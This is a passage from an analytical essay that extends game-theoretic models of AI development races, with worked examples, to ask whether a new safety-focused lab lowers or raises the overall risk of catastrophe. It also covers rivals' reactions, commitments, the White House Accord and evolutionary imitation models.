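The newcomer could do more good if it paced only while the others did. Any firm that started racing would then face two racing rivals instead of one. With the invented numbers, the profits of three racing firms would shrink by 20% a year, so they would prefer to pace together at any level of hazard. This result is too optimistic, because each rival would probably take less business with three firms competing. The strategy also requires a lab founded on caution to be willing to race and to convince the others that it would, which it can't do if it has sworn never to race. The other firms would also have one more lab to watch for hidden progress.

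In the model of states, a cautious newcomer that starts as a laggard adds little danger of its own, because it would rather lose than gamble. Its effect on a hostile laggard is less clear. The authors suspect that extra competitors increase the risk, because each one makes it less likely that a patient player will win with a safe technology. A hostile laggard might therefore gamble sooner. But if the hostile laggard minds losing to the newcomer less than losing to its old enemy, the newcomer's arrival could make it less inclined to gamble.

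The newcomer's position in the race also affects the risk. In the three-player extension, one leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the laggards' technology is weak, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards' technology is strong. Between these extremes, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. A newcomer that enters level with the leader could therefore lower the risk in some races and raise it in others, even if it were no more careful than the rest.

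## Adding a cautious team: worked examples

The two calculations below can be done by hand and show when a cautious entrant lowers the risk. They are new extensions of published models, and nobody has reviewed them. The first gives each team in the precipice model its own level of enmity. The second makes the winner depend on luck, so a slow, careful lab has some chance of winning.

### When teams have different enmities

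Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity. Suppose instead that each rival j has its own enmity e_j towards the leader, while capabilities remain public. Let ∆_j be the leader's lead over rival j, and let s be the leader's safety.

By the same reasoning as in the original model, rival j overtakes when s is greater than ∆_j/e_j. The leader has to deter all its rivals at once, which gives

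leader's safety = the smallest of 1 and ∆_j/e_j over all rivals j.

This rule doesn't depend on the leader's own enmity. The strongest team can match any rival's score while being safer, so it prefers to win even if it feels no enmity toward the others.

Another rival adds a number to the list from which we take the smallest. An entrant that stays behind the leader and takes nothing from the other teams can therefore reduce the leader's safety or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, however much the entrant cares about safety.

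A team might have low enmity for several reasons. Bova and colleagues mention that coming first may bring only a small advantage, or that a disaster may threaten the wider economy a firm depends on. A fear of extinction also lowers enmity.

If two incumbents with full enmity have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6, the lead is 0.4, so the leader's safety is also 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The next table adds a third team.

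| Entrant's capability | Entrant's enmity | Winner's safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | – | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | Any | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 or less | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1.2 | Any | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1.4 | Any | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1.7 | Any | 0.7 | 30% |

At 0.8, the entrant is only 0.2 behind the leader. With full enmity, it would overtake any leader whose safety exceeded 0.2. With an enmity of 0.5, it tolerates a safety level of up to 0.4. The older rival already imposes that limit, so the cautious entrant neither lowers nor raises the leader's safety.

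An entrant with a capability of 1.2 takes the lead, and its own enmity no longer matters. The former leader is now 0.2 behind with full enmity, so the entrant has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, though its founders may have wanted to be much more careful. The entrant lowers the risk only if its lead over the former leader is larger than the former leader's lead over its own rival was, which here requires a capability above 1.4. At 2.0, it can stay ahead with full safety.

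For enmities below 1, the rule gives the safest of several equilibria. A team that will lose anyway gives up nothing by taking less care than it would like, but this forces the leader to cut its own safety too. With the entrant at 0.8 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety could fall as low as 0.2. A cautious entrant has no reason to take less care than it would like, so the safest equilibrium seems the fairest to use.

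### The average over many races

The examples depend on the capabilities I picked, but if the entrant has no enmity and draws its capability from the same range as the incumbents, adding it does not change the average risk over random draws.

If the entrant comes second or lower, it never tries to overtake, so the leader can ignore it. The entrant changes the race only if it comes first. The gap that matters is then between the entrant and the top incumbent, instead of between the top two incumbents. When capabilities are drawn from one uniform range, these two gaps follow the same distribution, so the entrant widens the gap as often as it narrows it, and by as much. This holds for any range and any number of incumbents, provided the incumbents share one level of enmity.

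An entrant with any enmity above zero raises the average risk. With two incumbents, full enmity between them and µ = 2, the risk is 42% before the entrant joins. It stays at 42% if the entrant's enmity is 0, rises to 47% if it is 0.5, and rises to 53% if it is 1. To lower the average risk, a cautious entrant has to be stronger than a typical team as well as better motivated.

### A vow of full safety

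A cautious entrant may have committed to more safety rather than merely valuing it more, which makes a large difference in this model. Suppose the entrant promises full safety and keeps the promise, so it scores 1 less than its capability. The incumbents are again at 1.0 and 0.6 with full enmity.

| Entrant's capability | Risk if it adjusts its safety | Risk if it insists on full safety |
|---|---|---|
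| 1.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 1.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.7 | 30% | 70% |
| 1.9 | 10% | 90% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% |

If the entrant's capability is 1.2, its vow leaves it with a score of 0.2, which is too low to threaten any other team. The old leader wins with a safety of 0.4, as before. If the entrant's capability is 1.7, it scores 0.7, and the old leader can beat it only by cutting its own safety to 0.3. The vow then lets a less careful team win and makes that team even less careful. Once the entrant is a threat, the danger increases the closer it comes to winning, as long as it still loses, because the leader must cut more safety to beat it.

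This result depends on full enmity. If the incumbents' enmity is 0.5, the old leader prefers a safe win by the entrant, worth 0.5, to its own gamble, worth 0.3. An entrant at 1.7 then keeps its vow, wins and brings the risk to zero.

### When the newcomer splits off from an existing team

In the examples so far, the new lab has taken nothing from the others. But many new labs start with people from an existing lab, which then loses them.

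In this example, a group leaves the team at 1.0, which falls to 0.9, and founds a team at 0.7. The third team stays at 0.6. With full enmity between all teams, the leader is only 0.2 ahead of the splinter group, so the risk rises from 60% to 80%. If the splinter group's enmity is 0.5, it would accept a leader with a safety of 0.4. But the team at 0.6 still has full enmity and is 0.3 behind the leader, so the risk is 70%. Even if the splinter group had no enmity, the risk would stay at 70%, because the leader's fall to 0.9 reduced its lead over the third team from 0.4 to 0.3.

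If the group leaves the second-ranked team instead, the new team lowers the risk. Suppose the second-ranked team falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the newcomer starts at 0.5. The leader is then 0.5 ahead of both, and the risk falls to 50% even if the newcomer has full enmity. Which team the staff leave can therefore matter more than their intentions. OpenAI was probably leading when Anthropic's founders left it, which would make their case closer to the first example, although both companies have grown far beyond their staff of 2021.

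### Letting luck decide

These results depend on the rule that the highest score always wins, so a tiny increase in speed can turn a certain loss into a certain win. A commenter on the forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* doubted that such jumps happen in practice, because labs don't know who will win and a lab that comes second may still capture a lot of value.

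The second extension removes the jump. Each of n labs has the same resources and puts a share a into speed and the rest into safety. A lab's chance of winning is its own share divided by the sum of all the shares. If it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability a. Enmity is 1, so only a lab's own safe win is worth anything to it. If the rivals' shares add up to A, the lab expects

a/(a + A) × (1 − a).

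A small increase in a raises the first factor at a proportional rate of A/(a(a + A)) and lowers the second at a rate of 1/(1 − a). The lab does best where the two rates are equal. With n identical labs, A is (n − 1)a, and the condition becomes

(n − 1)/(na) = 1/(1 − a), so a = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

The winner fails with probability a, so a is also the risk. It is 33% with two labs, 40% with three, 43% with four and 44% with five, and it never passes 50%, however many labs compete.

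The forum post derives a more general condition for two players, and it gives the same answer. A player should move resources into speed as long as

(relative fall in safety)/(relative rise in the chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins.

At full enmity, the right-hand side is 1. For two labs with equal shares, the left-hand side is 2a/(1 − a), which is below 1 when a is less than one third.

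### An entrant that sticks to a low speed

Now let a third lab join the two incumbents and put a fixed share z into speed, whatever the others do. It has the same resources as they do and fails with probability z if it wins. Each incumbent now faces rivals whose shares add up to a + z, and its best choice satisfies

3a² + (2z − 1)a − z = 0.

With z = 0 this gives one third, and with z = 0.4 it gives 0.4, as expected. The overall risk is the average of the three labs' risks, weighted by their chances of winning: (2a² + z²)/(2a + z).

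| Entrant's share for speed | Incumbents' share | Entrant's chance of winning | Risk if incumbents did not react | Risk when they react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 33.3% | – | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 34.8% | 6.7% | 31.4% | 32.8% |
| 8% | 35.5% | 10.1% | 30.6% | 32.7% |
| 16% | 37.1% | 17.8% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 37.7% | 21.0% | 30.3% | 34.0% |
| 30% | 39.0% | 27.8% | 32.3% | 36.5% |
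| 40% | 40.0% | 33.3% | 35.8% | 40.0% |

The entrant lowers the risk only if it puts less than about 16% of its resources into speed, which is under half of what the incumbents put in. The best value is about 8%, which lowers the risk by only 0.6 percentage points. The reduction is small because a very slow lab rarely wins and a faster one is no longer especially safe.

With an entrant at 8%, the incumbents speed up slightly because they now have more competition to beat, and this cancels about 78% of the benefit. If they had stayed at one third, the risk would have fallen by 2.7 points. We can call the cancelled share the offset. With an entrant at 16%, the offset is 100%.

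The effect stays small when the contest is made more or less decisive. If chances of winning are proportional to the square of the speed share, the two-lab risk is 50%, and the best entrant lowers it by about half a percentage point. If they are proportional to the square root, the two-lab risk is 20%, and the best entrant lowers it by 0.6 points. Halving everyone's enmity in the original contest also gives a two-lab risk of 20%. The best entrant then lowers the risk by 0.7 points, but an entrant that puts more than a ninth of its resources into speed raises it.

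### What share would a well-meaning lab choose?

The model does not yet explain why the entrant would pick 8%. Suppose it has no enmity and wants whoever wins to be safe. It takes the incumbents' shares as given and chooses its own share, z, to minimise the overall risk. Its best reply is about 0.45 times the incumbents' share. When all three labs make their best replies to each other, the incumbents put 37.2% into speed and the entrant puts in 16.7%.

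The risk is then 33.4%, slightly higher than without the entrant. The entrant's motives are perfect, and its choice would be right if the other teams' behaviour were fixed, but it doesn't account for how its own speed makes them go faster. To lower the risk by entering, it must go slower than the speed it calculates to be best.

The forum post also considers a lab whose rival is likely to win and likely to fail at safety. The lab starts with a chance p of winning. As it gives up safety, that chance rises steadily towards one half, while its safety falls steadily to the rival's level. According to a correction in the comments, the lab should move resources into speed if p is below one quarter. A careful lab with a small chance of winning therefore has a reason to become less careful, even if it would be just as happy with a safe win by the rival.

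### Changing an old lab compared with founding a new one

The same caution reduces risk far more when it comes from a lab that is already racing. If two labs start with speed shares of one third each and one cuts its share to 8%, its rival's best reply is to drop from 33% to 21%, and the overall risk falls from 33% to 18%. Adding a third lab with the same 8% share lowered the risk only to 32.7%.

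Replacing a risky lab with a cautious one lowers the risk in two ways. There is one fewer risky lab, and the remaining incumbent faces less competition, so extra speed adds less to its chance of winning. If the cautious lab joins as a newcomer instead, each incumbent faces more competition.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* gives a different reason why a lab might slow down against a cautious player. If the rival's system is much safer than its own, the lab loses little when the rival wins, and should move resources into safety. This also depends on how much the lab values a rival's safe win, though the post's wording suggests that it is enough for the rival to be many times safer. In the example just given, the cautious lab's system is safe 92% of the time and the incumbent's was safe 67% of the time, a ratio of 1.38. The argument then applies only if the incumbent's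 enmity is below about 0.28. At full enmity it doesn't apply, and the incumbent slows down only because its opponent is easier to beat.

### An entrant with safer methods

The entrant might be able to go as fast as the others and still be safer, because it has better people or techniques. Suppose it puts the same share into speed as the incumbents, so that all three are at 40% and each wins a third of the time. The incumbents fail 40% of the time. For the overall risk to return to its old level of 33.3%, the entrant must fail 20% of the time, which is half the incumbents' risk per unit of speed.

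A perfectly safe entrant at the same speed would reduce the risk to 26.7%. That is a much larger improvement than any slow lab can achieve in this model, because the entrant wins often.

But safer methods lower the risk substantially only if the entrant doesn't use them to go faster. If an entrant has half the incumbents' risk per unit of speed and cares only about winning safely itself, it chooses a speed share of about 70%. The incumbents respond by choosing 42%, and the overall risk is 39%, barely below the 40% with three identical labs. The entrant wins 46% of the time and fails in 35% of those wins.

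More money can have the same effect as better methods. An entrant with five times the resources of each incumbent can put 8% of them into speed and go as fast as an incumbent that puts in 40% of its own. The overall risk is then 29.3%. This may be the most favourable case for a cautious lab, but it assumes that someone will give the most money to the lab that promises to spend the smallest share of it on winning.

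### A break-even test

All these examples fit one formula, as long as only the winner's system can cause a disaster. We need four quantities:

- r0 is the average risk if an incumbent wins and the entrant had stayed out.
- r1 is the same average after the entrant has joined.
- rS is the risk if the entrant wins.
- p is the entrant's chance of winning.

If several incumbents differ in risk, the averages give more weight to those more likely to win. Without the entrant, the overall risk is r0. With it, the overall risk is p·rS + (1 − p)·r1. Entry helps if

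p·rS + (1 − p)·r1 < r0.

Rearranging, and assuming that the entrant is safer than the incumbents it faces, we get

p > (r1 − r0)/(r1 − rS).

The numerator is the harm the entrant does by making the incumbents hurry, and the denominator is the good it does each time it wins in place of an incumbent.

The entrant with an 8% risk of its own raises the incumbents' risk from 33.3% to 35.5%, so to pass it must win at least 2.2/27.5, or 8%, of the time. It passes because it wins 10% of the time. The entrant with a 20% risk raises the incumbents' risk to 37.7% and must win 25% of the time. It fails because it wins only 21% of the time. In the precipice model, the entrant's chance of winning, p, is either 0 or 1. An entrant that trails can pass only by lowering r1, which it can't do if it takes nothing from the others. An entrant that leads passes if its own risk is below r0.

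The following table shows the chance of winning that an entrant would need if the incumbents' risk was 20% before it arrived. The numbers are invented.

| Incumbents' risk after entry | Entrant's risk 0% | Entrant's risk 5% | Entrant's risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Any chance | Any chance | Any chance |
| 21% | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| 22% | 9% | 12% | 17% |
| 25% | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| 30% | 33% | 40% | 50% |

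The first row shows the founders' case. If the incumbents would behave the same way whether or not the new lab existed, any safer lab with a chance of winning reduces the overall risk. Altman's premise that somebody will build the system anyway amounts to this assumption about the incumbents. The later rows show how quickly the case weakens if the assumption is only nearly true. An increase in the incumbents' risk from 20% to 25% would be hard to detect from outside, but a new lab with a 5% risk of its own would then need a one-in-four chance of winning just to keep the overall risk at 20%.

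A new lab that is less safe than the incumbents were before it entered can't lower the overall risk unless it makes them slow down. Being safer than the incumbents are now isn't enough, because its entry may have caused some of their current risk.

The value of p should be the chance that the entrant builds the system that determines whether there is a disaster, which may differ from its chance of commercial success. Gan, for instance, defines a lab's chance of winning as its chance of taking the commercial prize, and separates that from arriving first. A lab that arrives second but sells more would have a high chance of winning in Gan's sense, even though another lab built the system that determined whether there was a disaster.

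### When losing systems can also do harm

The break-even test assumes, as the precipice model does, that a lab's system does no harm if the lab loses. If several labs finish dangerous systems and deploy them, a win by a cautious newcomer doesn't remove the harm a riskier lab's system could do.

We now change the second model so that every lab's system can cause a disaster, each with its own independent probability, whichever lab wins. At full enmity, the labs choose the same shares as before, because the risk of a disaster from a rival's system lowers the expected value of winning by the same proportion whatever a lab does about its own safety. We can therefore compare the two cases directly.

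| Labs | Risk if only the winner's system counts | Risk if every system counts |
|---|---|---|
| Two incumbents | 33% | 56% |
| Plus an entrant with 8% in speed | 33% | 62% |
| Plus a perfectly safe entrant with 40% in speed | 27% | 64% |
| Plus an identical third lab | 40% | 78% |

With two incumbents, the chance that neither system fails is (2/3)² = 44%, so the risk is 56%. The perfectly safe entrant adds no danger of its own, and in the first column it gives the best result of any newcomer so far. In the second column it raises the risk from 56% to 64%, because competition from it raises each incumbent's chance of failure from 33% to 40%, and the incumbents' systems are now dangerous even when the entrant wins.

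The entrant's chance of winning has dropped out of the test altogether. With two incumbents, entry now helps only if

(1 − r1)²(1 − rS) > (1 − r0)².

This can hold only if r1 is below r0, so the newcomer must make the incumbents more careful. A newcomer with an 8% risk of its own would have to reduce each incumbent's risk from 33.3% to below 30.5%.

Reality is probably somewhere between the two columns. Suppose that each losing lab uses its system anyway with some probability q. The perfectly safe entrant then lowers the risk only if q is below about 36%. The entrant at 8%, which has a small benefit to begin with, lowers it only if q is below about 6%. A winner that could and would stop everyone else from using dangerous systems would bring q close to zero, but that is a lot to ask of a company, and a cautious one might well refuse.

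The weighted average of winners' and losers' safety described earlier doesn't work well for studying the entry of new labs. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) gives the losers a fixed total weight. This causes no problem with the two competitors it analyses, but it would be misleading with more. A third lab with a perfectly safe losing system would take over part of the losers' weight, so the risk would appear to fall even if the other two labs were as dangerous as before.

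At the opposite extreme, the overall risk equals that of the most reckless lab. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of something like this, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. If the incumbents keep the same shares as in the second model, the entrant at 8% raises the overall risk from 33.3% to 35.5%, entirely because the incumbents react to it. The entrant can lower the risk only by slowing the most reckless lab, since its own caution has no direct effect.

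## How rivals respond when one lab holds back

If systems from labs that lose the race can also cause a disaster, a cautious newcomer lowers the total risk only by making the other labs more careful. An existing lab that holds back also reduces the danger from its own system, so it can lower the total risk even if its rivals carry on as before. Those rivals may relax because a slow competitor is less of a threat, or hurry because the race has become easier to win.

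### When rivals relax and when they hurry

In Gan's model of the takeoff period, each of n labs has a business worth B whether it wins or loses, and one of them also gets a prize worth Π. Suppose all the labs are equally fast and one slows down a little. The others slow down too if

Π/B > n(n − 2),

and speed up if Π/B is smaller.

The condition depends on how much a lab values a head start. A catastrophe would destroy everything the lab expects to have, so the lab weighs the extra risk against the percentage by which arriving earlier would increase what it expects to have.

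If three labs compete with B = 100 and Π = 300, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, so its expected payoff is B + Π/3 = 200. Arriving a month earlier raises that chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which increases the expected payoff by about 5, or 2.5%.

If one lab drops out of contention, the other two each have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 250. A month's head start now adds about 1.9 percentage points to a lab's chance, slightly more than before, and is worth 5.6. But that is only 2.25% of the 250 the lab stands to lose. The lab slows down because, although the month is worth more than before, it also has more to lose.

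With a prize of only 50, the remaining labs instead speed up when one lab drops out, because the value of the extra month rises from 0.71% to 0.75% of what each of them expects.

The next table gives the threshold for different numbers of labs. The last column, n² − 3n + 1, extends Gan's formulas to the case where one lab almost stops.

| Labs | Π/B needed if one lab slows slightly | The same threshold as the prize's share of all the labs' stakes | Π/B needed if one lab almost stops |
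|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any | Any | Any |
| 3 | Above 3 | Above 50% | Above 1 |
| 4 | Above 8 | Above 67% | Above 5 |
| 5 | Above 15 | Above 75% | Above 11 |

When one lab in a two-lab race holds back, its rival always does too. In a race among five labs, a little restraint by one leads the others to hold back only if winning brings more than 15 times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Labs that expect to have a good business even in second place are probably below that threshold, but nobody has measured the ratio.

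In the worked example where one of two existing labs cut its speed, its rival slowed down considerably. That example assumed a losing lab gets nothing (B = 0), so it could only produce the reassuring response, in which the rival also slows down.

### One lab in three slows down

Gan also calculates what happens when one of three labs commits to putting less of its compute into capability research and the other two choose their best responses. All three start at 50%, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The chances of winning in the next table follow from Gan's contest function.

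| Restrained lab's research share | Its chance of the prize | Rivals' research share | Risk | Risk if a rule held all three labs to the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 33% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 19% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 14% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 1% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The three labs would choose a share of 0.06% if they maximised their joint payoff. If only one lab adopts that share, the risk falls by 18 percentage points, or 27% of the fall under a rule binding all three.

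Most of those 18 points come from the restrained lab itself. Each lab accounts for a third of the hazard, and this one has almost eliminated its third. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. Their slowdown to 35% removes only another 4 points.

The response is weak partly because Gan's example sets the prize at exactly three times B. This is the threshold for three labs, so a very small cut by one lab doesn't change the others' speeds. A larger prize would produce a stronger response. Gan's labs also choose their speeds only once, so unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibria, they cannot make their restraint depend on what a rival does.

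### Is a restrained lab better than no lab?

The table compares a restrained lab with a racing one, but judging a cautious entrant requires comparing it with no entrant at all. Gan finds a risk of 53% with two racing labs and 57% when a third lab that has almost stopped joins them. The third lab's presence therefore seems to add more risk than its restraint removes.

That comparison isn't fair because removing the third lab from the main version of the model also changes the other two in ways that a competitor's closure alone wouldn't. This version keeps the industry's total hazard at a given speed the same for any number of labs. With two labs instead of three, each accounts for half of the total instead of a third, so its system is one and a half times as dangerous at the same speed. Each lab also counts more of the danger as its own, which is why the two slow down to 11% research.

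If each lab's hazard instead stays fixed, as in Gan's alternative version, the formulas give a research share of about 35% and a risk of about 56% for two labs on their own. Adding the restrained third lab barely changes its rivals' speed and adds a little danger of its own. In this model, founding a lab that barely advances has roughly the same effect as not founding it.

An entrant that advances more quickly has a worse effect. With a third lab at 5% or 10%, its rivals put 44% or 46% into research, compared with about 35% without a third lab. A restrained third lab is therefore better than one that races, but worse than no third lab at all.

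This comparison leaves out the possibility that a cautious lab could make people safer by winning in place of a riskier one. That can't happen in Gan's model, because every lab goes through the takeoff period and adds danger on the way, whoever wins the commercial prize.

### Who pays for the restraint

We can calculate from Gan's payoff formula that a lab that cuts its research to 0.06% lowers its own expected payoff by about a fifth, even after allowing for the greater chance that everyone survives. The expected payoff of each of its two rivals more than doubles, because they are safer and now split almost all the chances of winning.

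A promise to go this slowly would also be hard to keep. If the restrained lab broke the promise and matched its rivals' 35%, its expected payoff would rise by nearly half. Gan makes the same point about a pledge by all the labs. At the slow shared pace, another month of delay reduces the total hazard by 0.25%, but a lab deciding for itself would accept the delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 8.3%.

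A milder commitment reduces the restrained lab's expected payoff much less. With a research share of 10%, the lab expects almost as much as it did when all three raced, but the risk falls only from 75% to 68%.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers of checks. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention how fast the companies develop AI.

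Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from going faster. The accord's audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. To see how much the risk would fall, Gan raises every lab's safety share and lets the labs choose their research shares again.

| Compute spent on safety | Research share when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule on research |
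|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the last row, the racing labs have stopped serving customers and put everything that isn't in safety into capability research. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would be roughly 46%, based on Gan's figures. By racing harder, the labs offset about 25% of the safety gain. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead of larger, they offset between 26% and 34%.

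A fall from 75% to 54% is slightly larger than what one lab achieves by almost stopping. So within the model, an accord that made every company spend five times as much on safety would do more than extreme restraint by one company. The accord sets no figure for safety spending, though, and we can't use Gan's model to estimate how much safety work an audit would produce.

Gan's conclusion also depends on labs choosing their speeds without watching each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators, who could help firms hold back together only if firms learned of their rivals' hidden progress. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits.

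A binding rule on research speed could raise antitrust concerns because it would be an arrangement among competitors. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may do so. Gan's model can distinguish a rule about research speed from an agreement about prices, but it doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

### What a credible commitment can do

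Of the published work, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* addresses a cautious competitor most directly. It finds that ways to commit to caution, and the entry of a cautious public project, can improve welfare in some settings. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. The resulting race is safer and can leave all the firms better off.

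Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's result is more hopeful than Gan's example, but the two models don't necessarily conflict. They assume that firms see enormous value in being first. In Gan's model, that means a high ratio of Π to B, and when the ratio is high, rivals relax if one lab holds back.

Committing an existing firm to caution is different from adding a cautious new one. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. But it is less obvious why a firm would slow down when it gains another competitor.

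One reason could be that losing to a safe competitor isn't so bad. In the invented case used earlier, five firms race at a 60% risk of disaster, a safe win is worth 120 to the winner, and every firm loses 100 in a disaster. A firm expects −12 if it wins and −60 if a rival does, so it gains 48 by taking the win from a rival. If a public project with a 10% risk joins the race and wins, each firm expects −10, which is better than the −12 it expects from winning. A firm that is equally likely to take the win from any of its four private rivals or from the project therefore gains 38 on average instead of 48.

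The effect is weaker when there are so few firms that AGI is worth achieving. If the private firms' risk is only 30%, a firm expects a payoff of 54 from winning. It gains 84 by beating another private firm and 64 by beating the public project, so it has somewhat less reason to hurry when its rival is the public project, though it would still rather win.

This example covers only the incentive to take the win from someone else. It doesn't show what speeds the firms would choose, and an extra competitor also makes each firm less likely to win at its old speed.

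### When would cautious entry improve welfare?

Firms have reason to make way for the project only if it has a real chance of finishing first and they believe it is much safer than they are. In the example, a public project with a 60% risk would be just another rival.

The effect also depends on where the project gets its resources. Suppose two firms share a pool of 100 units and put 60% of it into speed. A public project then takes a third of the pool and puts 20% of that into speed. If the firms don't react, total spending on speed falls from 60 to about 47, and it returns to 60 only if they raise their speed share to 80%. If the project instead brings 50 units of new resources and puts 20% of them into speed, the total rises to 70. The firms would then have to cut their speed share from 60% to 50% to bring it back to 60.

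A cautious new lab can lower risk but still fail to improve welfare if the slower race delays large benefits for little extra safety. Its entry therefore helps most when the existing race is very dangerous, and least when the other firms would have been fairly careful anyway.

### Can a private lab make the same commitment?

A cautious entrant has to commit to how it will divide its resources, not just to good intentions. Its rivals need to see that commitment before they choose their own speeds, and to expect the entrant to keep it even when breaking it becomes profitable. If they think the entrant will speed up as soon as it nears the lead, they have no reason to slow down.

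A government can write limits into a project's budget and legal mandate, and it doesn't need the project to make money. It can also justify the spending by the disasters it avoids. But a later government could change the mandate, especially if another country seemed to be getting ahead.

A private lab's position is weaker because it has to raise money from people who could invest in its rivals. In Gan's example, the lab that almost stops loses a fifth of its expected payoff, while the expected payoff of each rival more than doubles. An investor who cared only about returns would back one of the rivals. If that investor already owned part of the cautious lab, they would want it to break its promise.

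So the result only partly applies to a private lab. Such a lab could probably sustain mild restraint, which costs it little. It might manage more if its investors accepted lower returns, or if its governing documents stopped them from changing the policy. But the case for a cautious public project largely assumes that the entrant will stay cautious when caution is expensive, and a private founder would have to prove that.

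The difficulty of committing alone may also explain why AI companies ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita, one of the paper's authors, says these requests need not come from public-minded restraint. A firm may want a common rule because it reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

### Can a few safe players change a population?

In the models so far, each lab works out its best reply to its rivals. Evolutionary game theory instead models a population of players who copy whoever seems to be doing well, to see which behaviour spreads. If caution could spread by imitation, a cautious newcomer might affect the race even when no other lab changes speed in direct response to it.

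*To regulate or not* uses this approach for a race between pairs of developers. A safe player advances one step per round, and an unsafe player advances f steps. The first to finish takes a large prize, which the two players split if they tie. An unsafe player loses everything with probability R.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than anything earned on the way. Two safe players each expect half the prize. Two unsafe players also split it, and they finish f times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − R. Everyone does better if all play safe when (1 − R)f is below 1, which means

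R > 1 − 1/f.

Imitation needs a higher risk than that to favour safety. Suppose half the population is safe and half unsafe. Per round of a safe race, and counting the whole prize as 1, a safe player gets 1/2 against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets (1 − R)f against a safe player and half as much against an unsafe one. The safe players do better on average only if

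R > 1 − 1/(3f).

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all played safe, but imitation leads the population to unsafe development. Below 33%, taking the risk is better for the players as a group, so the researchers who proposed the model argue against imposing safety rules there.

With the same payoffs and a risk of 50%, a player facing a safe opponent gets 0.75 by playing unsafe and 0.5 by playing safe. Against an unsafe opponent, it gets 0.375 by playing unsafe and nothing by playing safe. Unsafe play is therefore better however many players are committed to safety. Those committed players even help the unsafe ones, who always beat them to the prize. At a risk of 70%, safety becomes the better choice only once more than about 82% of the population is already safe, a share that a few committed players can't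 produce.

Conditional caution doesn't help in a short race either. *To regulate or not* includes players who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Against an unsafe opponent, they fall behind in the first round, and matching its speed from then on doesn't close the gap. These players do much better in long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize.

The paper found the same thresholds when all the players in a race share the setback, not just the unsafe player. The shared setback still doesn't include harm to people outside the race.

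Fernández Domingos and Han applied a similar model to the payoffs in their experiment. In the model, unsafe strategies win when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, and conditional safety becomes the only equilibrium at 90%. But the participants behaved almost identically at 60% and 90%, so evolutionary equilibria may poorly predict what people do in a single short race.

Pledges work better in this kind of model when developers are punished for breaking them. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers can choose whether to join an agreement to act safely, and either their peers or an institution punishes only those who join and then break it. In a short race, this leads to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario the paper considers, whereas punishing all risk-taking can suppress risks worth taking. The White House Accord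 is also voluntary, but it has no penalties.

### Well-connected safe players

In the basic model, any two players are equally likely to meet. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places players on networks, where each one races against its neighbours and copies successful ones. On a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most players have few, unsafe development became much less common in short races.

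The researchers then turned players into "zealots" who always play safe, starting with the best connected players, or hubs. In a short race with a 50% risk, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe play among the others. Converting players with fewer links added less, and the effect soon levelled off. In a long race, converting only the largest hub, one player out of about a thousand, was usually enough to make the whole population play safe, even where more risk-taking would have been better for everyone.

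Hubs have this influence because a player's success is the sum of its results against all its neighbours. A safe hub can look successful because it takes part in many races, and its neighbours then copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's total by its number of links, the benefit of these networks almost disappeared. The result therefore depends on developers imitating large firms, whether or not those firms do well in each market.

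Frontier AI has a handful of leading labs, most of which compete directly with all the others, so the fully connected version seems closer to it than a network of a thousand players. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this field, adds that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all arms race. Shared safety benchmarks or joint testing could give developers reasons to cooperate that these models leave out.

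Even if the network model applies, it is a better argument for converting an established company than for founding a new one. Each new player in these scale-free networks starts with only two links and becomes a hub only if later arrivals connect to it. When a short race had too few committed players, or zealots, Cimpeanu and colleagues could not make up for the shortage by giving the zealots extra funding or speeding up their development.

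## Safety research that rivals can use

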